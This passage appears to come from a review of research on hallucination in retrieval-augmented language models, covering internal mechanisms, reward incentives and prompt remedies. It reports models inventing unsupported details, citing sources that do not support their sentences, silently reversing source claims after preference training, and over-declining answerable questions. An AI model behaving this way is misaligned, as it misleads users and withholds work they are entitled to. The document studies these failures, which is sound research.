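| | Before writing "50" | Before writing "email" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of that token before the network | 90% | 20% |
| Probability of that token after the network | 95% | 70% |
| P | 0.007 | 0.191 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| H | −0.89 | 0.08 |

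The network barely changes the prediction of "50", which closely matches the passage. It makes "email" the most likely token although little in the passage resembles it, so H is much higher for "email". Averaging H over the whole answer can hide this difference. If 5 tokens in an answer of 100 score like "email" and the rest like "50", the average is −0.84, close to the −0.89 of an answer in which every token scores like "50".

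In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores in faithful answers than in hallucinated ones, and the later feed-forward networks had higher scores in hallucinated answers. Sun and colleagues measured how well H separates the two groups by its AUC, the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random faithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On RAGTruth, the better of their two versions reached 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, 0.82 for Llama 2 13B and 0.75 for Llama 3 8B. These AUCs were only 0.02 to 0.04 above the best competing method for each model, although the lead was larger for the Llama 2 models on a second dataset, Dolly. *InterpDetect* (2025) adopted both the context and feed-forward scores for its detector.

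These correlations don't show where the details came from. A low E may be little more than a sign that a word is unsupported, since a detail missing from the passages will often differ in meaning from everything in them. P measures how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction, but that change may also have causes other than stored knowledge. In an example from *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2 1.5B read a passage that mentions "a pair of wings" and answered that a mosquito has two wings. The late feed-forward networks greatly raised the probability of "two" and "wings", although the passage supports both words.

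Sun and colleagues also found that the feed-forward networks contributed less when the model had learned the right answer than when it had not and hallucinated. High scores may therefore reflect guessing from general patterns more than recall of a particular fact. The promise of email support fits this explanation, because the model could produce it without having read about this company.

### Changing the parts

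To test for causation, Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads and amplified the suspect feed-forward networks. Both changes altered the probability of faithful answers far more than the same changes to other heads and networks did. These heads and networks therefore affect faithfulness, but the test doesn't prove that their normal activity causes unfaithful answers.

Their second intervention comes closer. Whenever H passed a threshold while the model was writing, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with the originals and judged the new ones more truthful overall. Because the method changes both parts, the gain could come from better use of the context, less influence from stored knowledge, or both.

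Li and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to find out which sentence of the context an answer depends on. They delete one sentence cᵢ at a time, keep the answer fixed, and add up how far the prediction of each answer token rⱼ moves. With question Q and context C:

JSD(cᵢ) = Σⱼ JSD(P(rⱼ | C, Q), P(rⱼ | C without cᵢ, Q))

Deleting the sentence about the Standard plan's limits should change the predictions of "3" and "50" a lot and that of "email" much less. In tests on three question sets, with four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the method was about 10.7% more accurate than earlier ones at finding the supporting sentence. If no deletion makes much difference, Li and colleagues infer that the model answered from stored knowledge or that the passages were irrelevant.

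They then looked for the heads and feed-forward networks whose outputs changed most when they deleted the key sentence. On 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, they scaled down the five highest-ranked heads and networks in Qwen2 7B when these pushed the model away from the word it went on to write. This lowered the hallucination rate from 13.4% to 8.2% and left accuracy almost unchanged, with the F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) going from 76.1 to 75.9. Scaling down randomly chosen parts lowered the hallucination rate only to 12.7% and cut the F1 score to 69.4.

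This was an intervention with a proper control, but the drop amounts to only about ten answers. Li and colleagues also counted an answer as hallucinated only if it contradicted a correct answer in the context, so an added promise of email support would not count. They had chosen the parts for their dependence on the context, so the result doesn't show that removing stored knowledge helps.

Heads also may not have fixed roles. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured stored knowledge switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Weakening a particular head may therefore help with one question and hurt with another.

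### A warning signal inside the model

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) examines smaller units than heads and layers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Xiong and colleagues selected the features most informative about whether an answer was hallucinated and trained a simple classifier on them. Its AUC on RAGTruth was 0.84 for Llama 2 7B and 0.90 for Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.75 and 0.82 for ReDeEP.

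One feature in Llama 3.1 8B becomes active on precise numbers that the passages do not support. For a question about candy thermometers, the passages gave 235–240°F for the "soft ball" stage of boiling sugar and 245–250°F for the "firm ball" stage. The model answered 245–250°F for the soft ball stage, and the feature was highly active on those numbers. The activity dropped when the researchers edited the passage to agree with the answer. It also dropped when they removed the context, although the answer then had no support.

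Removing the context made the feature less active, which should not have happened if the feature measured how much the model drew on stored knowledge. It seems instead to respond to a mismatch between the answer and the passages. The evidence is limited, since Xiong and colleagues tested only one example from each of three tasks and removed the context in only one of those examples.

They also changed a related feature directly. This one becomes active just before unsupported ages and dates, for instance after "at the age of" when the source gives no age. When they set it to zero, the model wrote "25", and when they made it strongly negative, the model wrote "30". When they made it strongly positive, the model wrote "an unspecified age". So although the feature accompanied hallucinations, increasing it made the output more faithful. The examples are few, but they show why the correlations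 in ReDeEP can't establish what causes hallucinations.

Unsupported details can also come from the answer the model has written so far, not just from the passages or its training. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, traced each part of an answer back to the text that influenced it. They report that hallucinated parts depended more on what the model had just written, and less on the passages, than faithful parts did. In their account, the model treats a phrase that should carry information from the passages as if it were only connecting text. For the Standard plan, the words "3 users, 50 GB of storage and" would then influence "email support" more than anything in the passage. This is compatible with the stored-knowledge view, because the model learned in training how such lists usually continue.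 It would also help explain why errors in RAGTruth tended to come near the end of an answer.

### Relevant passages that go unused

Studies of whole answers seem to support the stored-knowledge view more directly. Elchafei and colleagues found that models overrode relevant evidence in 28.4% of medical sub-questions and 42.3% of sub-questions from HotpotQA. They had split 3,000 HotpotQA questions into about 24,000 sub-questions, and evidence was missing in only 5.8% of these. They attribute the higher rate on HotpotQA to models' stronger stored knowledge of topics covered by Wikipedia, which appear often in training data.

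The study counts one case as overridden evidence even though the model used stored knowledge to fill a gap in the passages. The sub-question was whether the American football player Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy. When told to use only the passages, the model declined to answer. When it could also use stored knowledge, it correctly replied that he won in 1952. The study's own check gave this answer a support score of 0.103 on a scale from −1 to 1, and its explanation describes the retrieved evidence as insufficient.

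The same study shows why developers might tolerate the mixture. On complex medical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 0.176 when restricted to the passages and 0.357 when it could also use stored knowledge. Its answers were closer to the reference answers when it could use both, even if the passages supported less of their content.

Teng (2026), in *GRIP*, offers a more general account, "query dominance". The idea is that the question alone largely determines the answer, through the associations it calls up, while the passages have little influence. Let F(q, e) be the output for question q and evidence e, and let d measure the difference between two outputs. Teng compares evidence that supports one answer (e⁺) with evidence that supports another (e⁻), and the original question with a different one (q′):

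S_E = average of d(F(q, e⁺), F(q, e⁻))

S_Q = average of d(F(q, e⁺), F(q′, e⁺))

A model is query-dominant when S_E is small and S_Q is large, meaning that its output depends on the question but hardly on the evidence.

Teng's remedy is to retrain Llama 3 8B to receive the full question as usual, but also to receive evidence through a narrow, noisy channel of four numbers. The channel is too small to repeat what is in the question, so training should fill it with information that only the evidence can supply. The model also keeps short extracts from the passages as text for later steps. On HotpotQA, 8.6% of its claims were not supported by the retrieved evidence, compared with 31.7% for a standard system. The rate was 28.7% for a control that used the same procedure and extracts without the channel, so shorter passages and step-by-step reasoning can't account for most of the improvement.

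The program that counted unsupported claims also filtered the evidence during training, which could have made the measured rate too low. A separate checker found a rate of 10.1%, still far below the control's. Without the text extracts, the rate rose to 18.4%, so the channel was not enough by itself.

Teng also tested the model after replacing the contents of the channel with random values of the kind it normally holds. Accuracy fell by 35.3 points, compared with 7.5 points in a similar test of the control. This shows that the retrained model depends on the channel, as expected of a model trained to use it. It is weaker evidence that query dominance causes errors in ordinary models. Teng acknowledges that the experiments, all on one base model, do not prove the mechanism.

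### When the context overrides correct knowledge

Models often follow passages that contradict their stored knowledge, which suggests that this knowledge does not generally overpower the context. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 49. Yigit-Sert then supplied three passages with each question and counted how many of these correct answers became wrong.

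| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia, presumed correct | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two from Wikipedia, one misleading | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One from Wikipedia, two misleading | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three misleading | 56.8% | 56.3% |

When asked how many neurons the human brain has, one model first gave the accepted figure of about 86 billion. It answered 97 billion after being given misleading passages.

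The results call for caution because, in the top row, even correct passages spoiled more than a third of correct answers. Yigit-Sert selected these passages automatically, so some were probably incomplete or off topic. The increase over that row is a better measure of the effect of misleading content. When all three passages were misleading, the increase was 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 15 for Llama. Llama 3.1 8B itself wrote the false passages, in the style of an encyclopedia, and real errors may be less persuasive.

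Other evidence supports this. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, a review by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), cites benchmark results in which models relied heavily on retrieved text whether or not it was true. It adds that nobody yet understands how models resolve such conflicts. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, outdated documents also overrode most of GPT-5.5's correct medical answers.

An answer that repeats a misleading passage is false but faithful to the passage, so these results describe the reverse of the problem with the Standard plan. They rule out the simple claim that models favor their training over the passages. But a model could follow the passages wherever they conflict with its training and still use its training to add details they omit. A passage that never mentions email support, for example, doesn't contradict training that suggests the plan includes it. This explanation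 would fit RAGTruth, where baseless additions were far more common than conflicts.

Some stored knowledge is also harder to correct than the rest. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page to estimate how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. For stable facts about creative works, such as a film's director, this frequency mattered more than how often editors had revised the page. The paper also stresses that the task determines which source the model should follow. If a prompt begins "Based on this document", the model should follow the document even when it is wrong.

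### Do stronger models rely on memory more?

Stronger models have more stored knowledge to draw on, and Teng states that models neglect the context more as their capacity increases. That claim rests on other people's work, since the experiments in *GRIP* use only one model, which has 8 billion parameters.

Elchafei and colleagues' results appear to show the opposite. On medical sub-questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash overrode evidence in 12.5% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 34.4% and Llama 3 8B in 38.2%. But Gemini's implausibly high figure for missing evidence probably includes cases where it overrode evidence. Adding the two categories gives 33.1% for Gemini, 34.6% for GPT-4o mini and 38.3% for Llama. On HotpotQA, the same sums are 46.8%, 46.4% and 49.1%. Most of the apparent difference between the models comes from how the study sorted their failures.

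Yigit-Sert's results are mixed as well. With two misleading passages and one from Wikipedia, GPT-4o's error rate was 8 points higher than in the top row of the table, and Llama's was almost 17 points higher. GPT-4o may have relied more on its stored knowledge or been better at recognising the reliable passage. When all three passages were misleading, its advantage over Llama disappeared.

RAGTruth still offers the clearest comparison for unsupported additions. In it, GPT-4 gave less than a tenth as many faulty answers as the smallest Llama 2 model. GPT-4 has much more stored knowledge but added far less of it, or at least added it in ways the annotators were less likely to notice. This pattern may not hold for every pair of models, because in Mohammadi's pilot Claude Haiku 4.5 made more additions than Llama 3.1 8B when judged by the stricter grader.

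Researchers need access to a model's weights to score its heads and layers, and the studies of internal parts tested what causes hallucinations only in models of at most 13 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the strongest models of late 2026 combine context and training in the same way.

Stored knowledge can supply the words of an unsupported claim without determining whether the model writes them. When told to answer only from the material, Claude stopped making unsupported claims about the missing parts, even though the instruction did not change its stored knowledge.

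## Third explanation: training rewards answering over declining

In Mohammadi's pilot, Claude could decline but usually didn't until the prompt asked it to. Another explanation is that the model learned this default in training, where developers reward full, confident answers and give little or no reward for saying that information is missing. In this view, the model promises email support because complete-sounding answers earned high scores.

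*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of the argument. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The paper divides training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so if one rarely appears in that text, the model can only produce a plausible guess. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

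In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, and it could learn to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't learn this well enough because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers on a scale, and its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers who tune models to do well on these tests will therefore favor guessing.

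Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When the search returns nothing that settles the question, a guess may still earn the point, whereas declining earns nothing.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and declining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

S = p − k(1 − p)

Answering pays only if S is at least 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + k) ≥ k, so the condition is:

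p ≥ k/(k + 1)

With k = 4, the threshold is 0.8. With k = 0 it is zero, so guessing scores better on average than declining if there is any chance of being right.

Say a customer asks how quickly support replies, the passages don't mention it, and the model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. With k = 0, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and declining earns nothing, so the model should guess. With k = 4, guessing earns 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 points on average, so the model should decline, even though its guess is just as likely to be right.

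Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold t in the question itself and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is the same rule rearranged. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and 0.75 gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2).

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, shows how much the scoring matters by comparing two models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model is ahead by two percentage points. With a penalty of k = 1 for each wrong answer, the older model scores −0.51 and the newer one −0.04.

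### Three products, one set of documents

Do Rosario and colleagues applied this scoring, with k = 4, to three commercial systems over three rounds of 1,000 questions, including the 18 that the documents could not answer. The researchers did not tell the systems how they would score the answers. Three models from different companies graded the answers, and all three agreed on 98.9% of them.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | Google (Gemini 3 Flash) | CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
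|---|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% |
| Declined | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Right, when the system answered | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Answered when the documents lacked the answer | 22.2% | 98.1% | 16.7% |
| Score with k = 1 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| Score with k = 4 | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| Score with k = 9 | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 |

The three systems were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they differed in how readily they declined. Google's system ranks first on plain accuracy because it answered nearly everything, and it ranks last with k = 9.

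Part of that fall comes from another scoring choice. Do Rosario and colleagues counted every answer to the 18 questions as wrong, even if it was true, because the documents could not support it. Google's system gave 33 such true answers over the three rounds. If these counted as right, Google's system would lead with k = 1 and still be ahead of CustomGPT.ai's system with k = 9. A buyer who wants true answers and one who wants answers supported by the documents could therefore rank the products differently at the same penalty.

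The OpenAI and Google systems received an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but the platform of CustomGPT.ai, the researchers' employer, didn't accept one with each request. This put CustomGPT.ai at a disadvantage, yet it still declined most often. With only 18 unanswerable questions, only Google's system clearly differs from the other two. The 95% intervals run from 9% to 29% for CustomGPT.ai and from 13% to 35% for OpenAI, and they are probably too narrow because they treat three attempts at one question as independent.

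In the test, equally accurate products differed greatly in how readily they answered, but training may not have caused the difference, because the products also use different retrievers and rules. CustomGPT.ai's system declined 289 times on questions that the documents did answer, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no citations. Google's search returned passages for nearly every request. Claude may have declined more often because it more often had no passages to work from.

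### Changing only the reward

A better test is to train the same model twice with different rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way to answer short factual questions from retrieved passages. One version received +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other received 0 for declining. The first reward gives declining the same score as a wrong answer, so the training does not favor declining.

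| Llama 3.1 8B, average of four question sets | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Declining scores −1, like a wrong answer | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Declining scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The first reward made the model more accurate and almost eliminated declining. The second cut wrong answers by more than half but lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. The second reward corresponds to k = 1, so the model should answer only when it has at least an even chance of being right. The results fit that rule, since the model trained with the first reward gave about 37 more answers per 100 questions than the one trained with the second, and only about 8 of those were right.

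Both runs used the same retrieved passages and started from the same stored knowledge, so the result is strong evidence that rewards affect guessing. But Wei and colleagues compared short answers with reference answers and did not check whether the passages supported each detail.

The mix of training questions also matters. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reinforcement training on maths problems could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with supplied passages: two Llama models trained only on questions that the passages answered went on to answer every question whose passage lacked the answer. An even mix of answerable and unanswerable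 questions worked best.

Rewarding restraint can make a model decline too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, the values Wei and colleagues used, a model can decline so often early in training that it never recovers. Once all its sampled answers to a question are refusals, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them.

### Reasoning and faithfulness

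Developers often train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, by rewarding correct final answers. If that reward encourages guessing, these models should be more likely to answer when the passages are insufficient. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 3,344 questions, each with one passage that contained the answer and a minimally edited version that did not. They told 39 open models to answer only from the passage and otherwise to say "I don't know". Thirty-five of the models answered without the necessary information clearly more often than they declined when they had it.

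Twelve of the models can run with or without reasoning, and switching it on increased unwarranted answers in ten of them. The rate for Qwen3.6 27B rose from 27.9% to 56.6%, while the rate for Qwen3.5 9B fell from 32.1% to 17.3%. This compares two modes of the same model, not models with and without reasoning training, so it is only indirect evidence about rewards. Zhang and colleagues suggest such rewards as one possible cause. They also found that every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the passage didn't contain it, and that larger models usually did so more often, which suggests that the models were using stored knowledge.

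*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) first taught Qwen2.5 7B to search medical sources and justify its answers with citations, then continued training with a reward based only on whether the final answer was right. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims without a supporting citation also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. Another version rewarded a right answer only if every claim cited a passage that supported it. This reduced the share to 4.7%, with accuracy at 75.1%.

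The study is relevant to added details because the answer-only reward improved the final answers but worsened their justifications. When Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant text, the model with the stricter reward lost 17 points of accuracy, while the model with the answer-only reward lost 5. The second model had apparently learned to answer from stored knowledge and add citations afterwards. Some of the 31.8% may be supported claims that lacked a citation, and the experiments cover only models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also found that three search models trained on final answers were far from faithful to what they retrieved.

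### Details nobody asked the model to guess

The model in the Standard-plan example did not need to guess, since the passage answered the question. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood. Under that rule, "3 users and 50 GB of storage" gets the full point, and adding the promise of email support can only lose it. The argument about guessing explains why models answer questions they should decline, perhaps including the false-premise questions in the legal study. It explains an unnecessary addition only if extra details raise the score or leave it unchanged.

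Unsupported additions to an answer lose no points when the grader checks only the requested fact, as with Chen and colleagues' answer-only reward. They may even be rewarded in preference training, where people or models choose the better of two answers and training makes answers like it more likely. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that the chosen answers in such data tend to be longer. It also cites a study of training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In that study, criteria that reward the presence of some content carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them. Criteria that reward the absence of something showed no such link to length. With a criterion such as "mentions the support options", an unsupported promise of email support would earn points unless another criterion checked it against the passage.

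Many developers train a separate reward model to stand in for human judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that such models often favor longer answers even when the extra length adds no substance. However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art reward models can overcorrect and penalize long answers.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested reward models on pairs of answers to questions with retrieved passages. When the passages lacked the answer, Skywork-Reward-8B, a reward model from 2024, preferred declining to an unsupported answer in only 2% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. In pairs that differed in conciseness, it chose the more concise answer 37% of the time. Two other specialist models preferred declining in 32% and 50% of pairs, so the bias varies in strength.

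Most of the general-purpose models in the same test favored shorter answers, but this is weak evidence against the claim about length because the scoring method favors short answers. Franzone and colleagues scored these models by adding up the log-probabilities of all the words in an answer, and every additional word lowers that sum.

A preference for longer answers also doesn't necessarily make individual claims less reliable. Longer answers contain a higher share of unsupported claims only if the added claims are less reliable than the rest. In the legal study, GPT-5 with BM25 wrote the longest answers about the GDPR and had the lowest claim-level error rate.

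Preference training can also reduce faithfulness for reasons unrelated to guessing or length. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise texts whose claims conflicted with what the models had learned. On safety-related texts, Tulu 3 70B silently reversed the source's claim in 6.2% of summaries before preference training and 46.9% after. The researchers suggest that the training had penalised models for repeating harmful claims. These errors contradict the source rather than add to it, so they don't explain the email support, but they show that a reward meant for one purpose can damage faithfulness.

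### What each explanation predicts

The explanations imply different ways to stop the promise of email support. Better retrieval should stop it if missing passages are the cause, but not if stored knowledge is. If rewards are the cause, the same model with the same passages should add fewer unsupported claims after training that penalises them, and more when a question seems to call for a complete answer.

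The experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues confirm, for small open models, the prediction about training. They don't rule out stored knowledge as a cause, and Chen and colleagues' test with irrelevant passages suggests that training and stored knowledge both contributed.

The reward explanation is harder to test on commercial models, since companies rarely publish the rewards they use. It also doesn't establish how hard the tendency to answer is to change after training. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which assumes that a model can adjust its confidence threshold for answering when told to. If it can, an operator who cannot retrain the model may still be able to change how readily it answers by adding a sentence to the prompt.

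## What changes to the prompt achieve

Operators can edit a prompt in minutes, so this is usually the first remedy they try. Changing the prompt is also a way to test the explanations for hallucination, because the retrieved passages and the model's stored knowledge stay the same.

However, many tests change several things at once. Mohammadi's pilot instructed the models both to use only the material and to point out gaps, so it is unclear which instruction produced the result.

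### Using only the context

Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* has one of the strictest wordings. It tells the model to treat the context as "the absolute limit of truth" and not to infer anything from it. This is stricter than faithfulness requires, since a claim implied by the context is still supported by it. Elsewhere in the guide, Google warns that a blanket "do not infer" can make the model fail at simple arithmetic or at combining facts from different parts of a document. The better wording given there allows deductions from the text and rules out only outside information.

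Google also advises putting restrictions last, because the model may drop them if they come too early in a complex prompt. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) offers some support. It asked models that search the web to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the whole prompt after each page a model opened fixed 41 of 157 failed attempts, although simply trying again might have fixed a few of them too.

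*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, September 2026) shows how strictly a model can follow its prompt. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight so that it would run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. For each question, the retriever picked three passages from about 19,600 sentences of fact-checking evidence and ten passages that Fasolino had written. Fasolino prompted the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to say "Not enough information". Each condition had 147 runs, three for each of 49 questions, but only 37 of the questions were distinct.

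| What the model received | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Three retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but off-topic passages | 0% | 100% |
| No passages, and an instruction to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |

With off-topic passages, the model declined to answer all 147 times, although it could answer most of the same questions from stored knowledge. It was also about six points less accurate with retrieved passages than with none. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages and replied "Not enough information" with them. This happened on eight questions, all ones where the retriever had failed to find the relevant passage. Fasolino concludes that the context replaces stored knowledge rather than competing with it.

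The experiment can't show how much of the declining the instruction caused, because no run used off-topic passages without the instruction. Off-topic passages are also easier to recognise as useless than a page about the right plan that doesn't mention support. The six-point gap amounts to nine answers out of 147, and Fasolino cautions that the run without passages necessarily used a different instruction, so the two conditions don't match exactly. The questions also covered well-known subjects that the model had probably met in training. Stored knowledge would be far less useful for questions about a software company's current plans.

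The number of correct answers lost to the restriction depends heavily on the retriever. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses questions about the video game Minecraft, including some about features too new to be covered by the searched pages. In a side test, six open models, in nine configurations, received one passage with each question. Under a prompt that allowed only the passage, the models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. Under a prompt that also allowed stored knowledge, they declined 5–19% of the answerable ones.

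Much of this loss comes from retrieval. The retrieved passage was the one the question was based on in only 46% of the answerable cases, so a model that followed the prompt had to decline many of the others. But retrieval can't fully explain the highest rate, 78%. At most 54% of the passages lacked the answer, so that configuration must have declined at least 24% of the answerable questions even though the passage contained the answer.

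### Permission to decline

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, recommends telling the model explicitly that it may admit uncertainty. One sample prompt gives the model a phrase to use, "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this." If training never rewarded the model for declining to answer, this permission might offset the effect. A fixed phrase also lets a program count how often the model declines.

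Anthropic states that this can "drastically reduce false information" but gives no measurements. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested such an instruction on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions. The models should have declined 40 of the questions, because the context lacked the answer or contradicted itself. With the instruction, the share of questions answered wrongly or without support fell from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o, from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o mini and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also each declined one of the ten answerable questions.

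A help desk, by contrast, probably gets far more answerable questions than unanswerable ones. Suppose the context contains the answer to 900 of 1,000 customer questions. At GPT-4o's rates, the instruction would prevent about 38 unsupported answers and lose 90 correct ones. The 90 is extrapolated from a single declined question, so the true number could be much smaller or larger. An operator has to measure this loss on real questions, since it will barely show in a test set made up mostly of unanswerable ones.

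Thakur and colleagues provide a larger comparison on a single model, Qwen2.5 3B. With their usual prompt, it declined to answer 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. The figure rose to 75.7% when they gave it the prompt of Abstain-R1, a version of the same model with extra training in declining. Abstain-R1 itself reached 87.7% with that prompt, so the prompt alone accounts for 40 of the 52 percentage points between the original model and the trained one. With the new prompt, however, the original model attempted only 75.9% of the answerable questions.

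Models also sometimes refuse questions they could answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models chose "Unknown" on a set of questions and then had to answer them without that option. They got about 66% right, where guessing would have given 50%. This is consistent with their knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. In a system that should answer from its documents, though, such a refusal is a loss only if those documents support the answer.

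A model can also deny that something exists because the retrieved passages don't mention it. When Thakur and colleagues asked how many armor points copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give 0. The item was real but newer than the collection. Denials of this kind made up 13.8% of responses to unanswerable questions when the models had five retrieved passages, and some came right after the phrase that the prompt had prescribed for declining. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises that a lack of evidence shouldn't automatically become a factual "no". If the passage doesn't mention email support, "The Standard plan has no email support" is as unsupported as "The Standard plan has email support".

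### Quotations before the answer

For documents of more than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic suggests asking the model to copy out relevant quotations first and then answer using only those. Because the quotations come right before the answer, they should influence it more than a passage many pages back. They also make it easier to spot details in the answer that no quotation supports.

This only works if the quotations are real. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested methods in which the model writes quoted text into its answer. In technical fields, fewer than 40% of the extractions were exact. Some of the rest may differ from the source only in a comma or a word ending, but in the aircraft maintenance manuals that motivated the study, even a paraphrase can invalidate a procedure. A program can catch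 invented quotations by searching the context for each one, so it makes little sense to ask for quotations without that search.

The evidence that quoting improves answers is indirect. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that drafts an answer, selects supporting evidence and checks the answer's statements against the sources. Removing the selection step made the answers substantially less correct. Removing the check hardly affected correctness but made the citations less reliable. The system runs these steps as separate stages, so a single prompt that asks for quotations may achieve less.

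Quoting also makes the output longer, which costs operators more because they pay by the token. Anthropic offers a built-in citation feature whose quoted text doesn't count toward the output. A larger limitation is that the model can still hallucinate after a correct quotation. It could quote "3 users and 50 GB of storage" exactly and then wrongly add email support in the next line.

### A citation for every sentence

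OpenAI's *Citation formatting* suggests telling the model to include only citations "that support the cited response text". Anthropic goes further and has the model look for a quotation to support each claim after drafting, and delete the claim if it finds none. Requiring the model to name a source is meant to make it drop claims that have none.

A model can cite a source that doesn't support its claim. The largest recent count is *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong et al., 2026), which asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums and compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. In 30.6% of cases, the page did not support the model's sentence or the sentence distorted the page. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model, with GPT-5 at 42.3%. Most failures were complete fabrications rather than slight distortions. GPT-4o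 mini judged the citations and agreed well with human annotators on a sample.

Walters and colleagues report much lower rates, with bad citations in 1.0–9.4% of answers depending on the model. They counted a citation as bad only if the cited page contradicted the answer, so they would not count the promise of email support, which fails Seo and colleagues' test but contradicts nothing. They also found that bad citations were concentrated in outdated answers, where readers most need reliable ones. When a question asked for a source, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers, compared with 6 of 694 up-to-date ones.

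*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can answer from stored knowledge and add a citation afterwards, even when the citation supports its sentence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that earlier work found this for up to 57% of citations. Walters and colleagues note that this figure comes from one open model and documents that the researchers had deliberately altered, so it is closer to a worst case than a typical rate.

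How much text each citation covers also matters. For example, the model might write "The Standard plan includes 3 users, 50 GB of storage and email support within 24 hours (Plans page)" when the page supports only two of the three claims. A citation for each claim would expose the unsupported one, but it would also clutter the answer.

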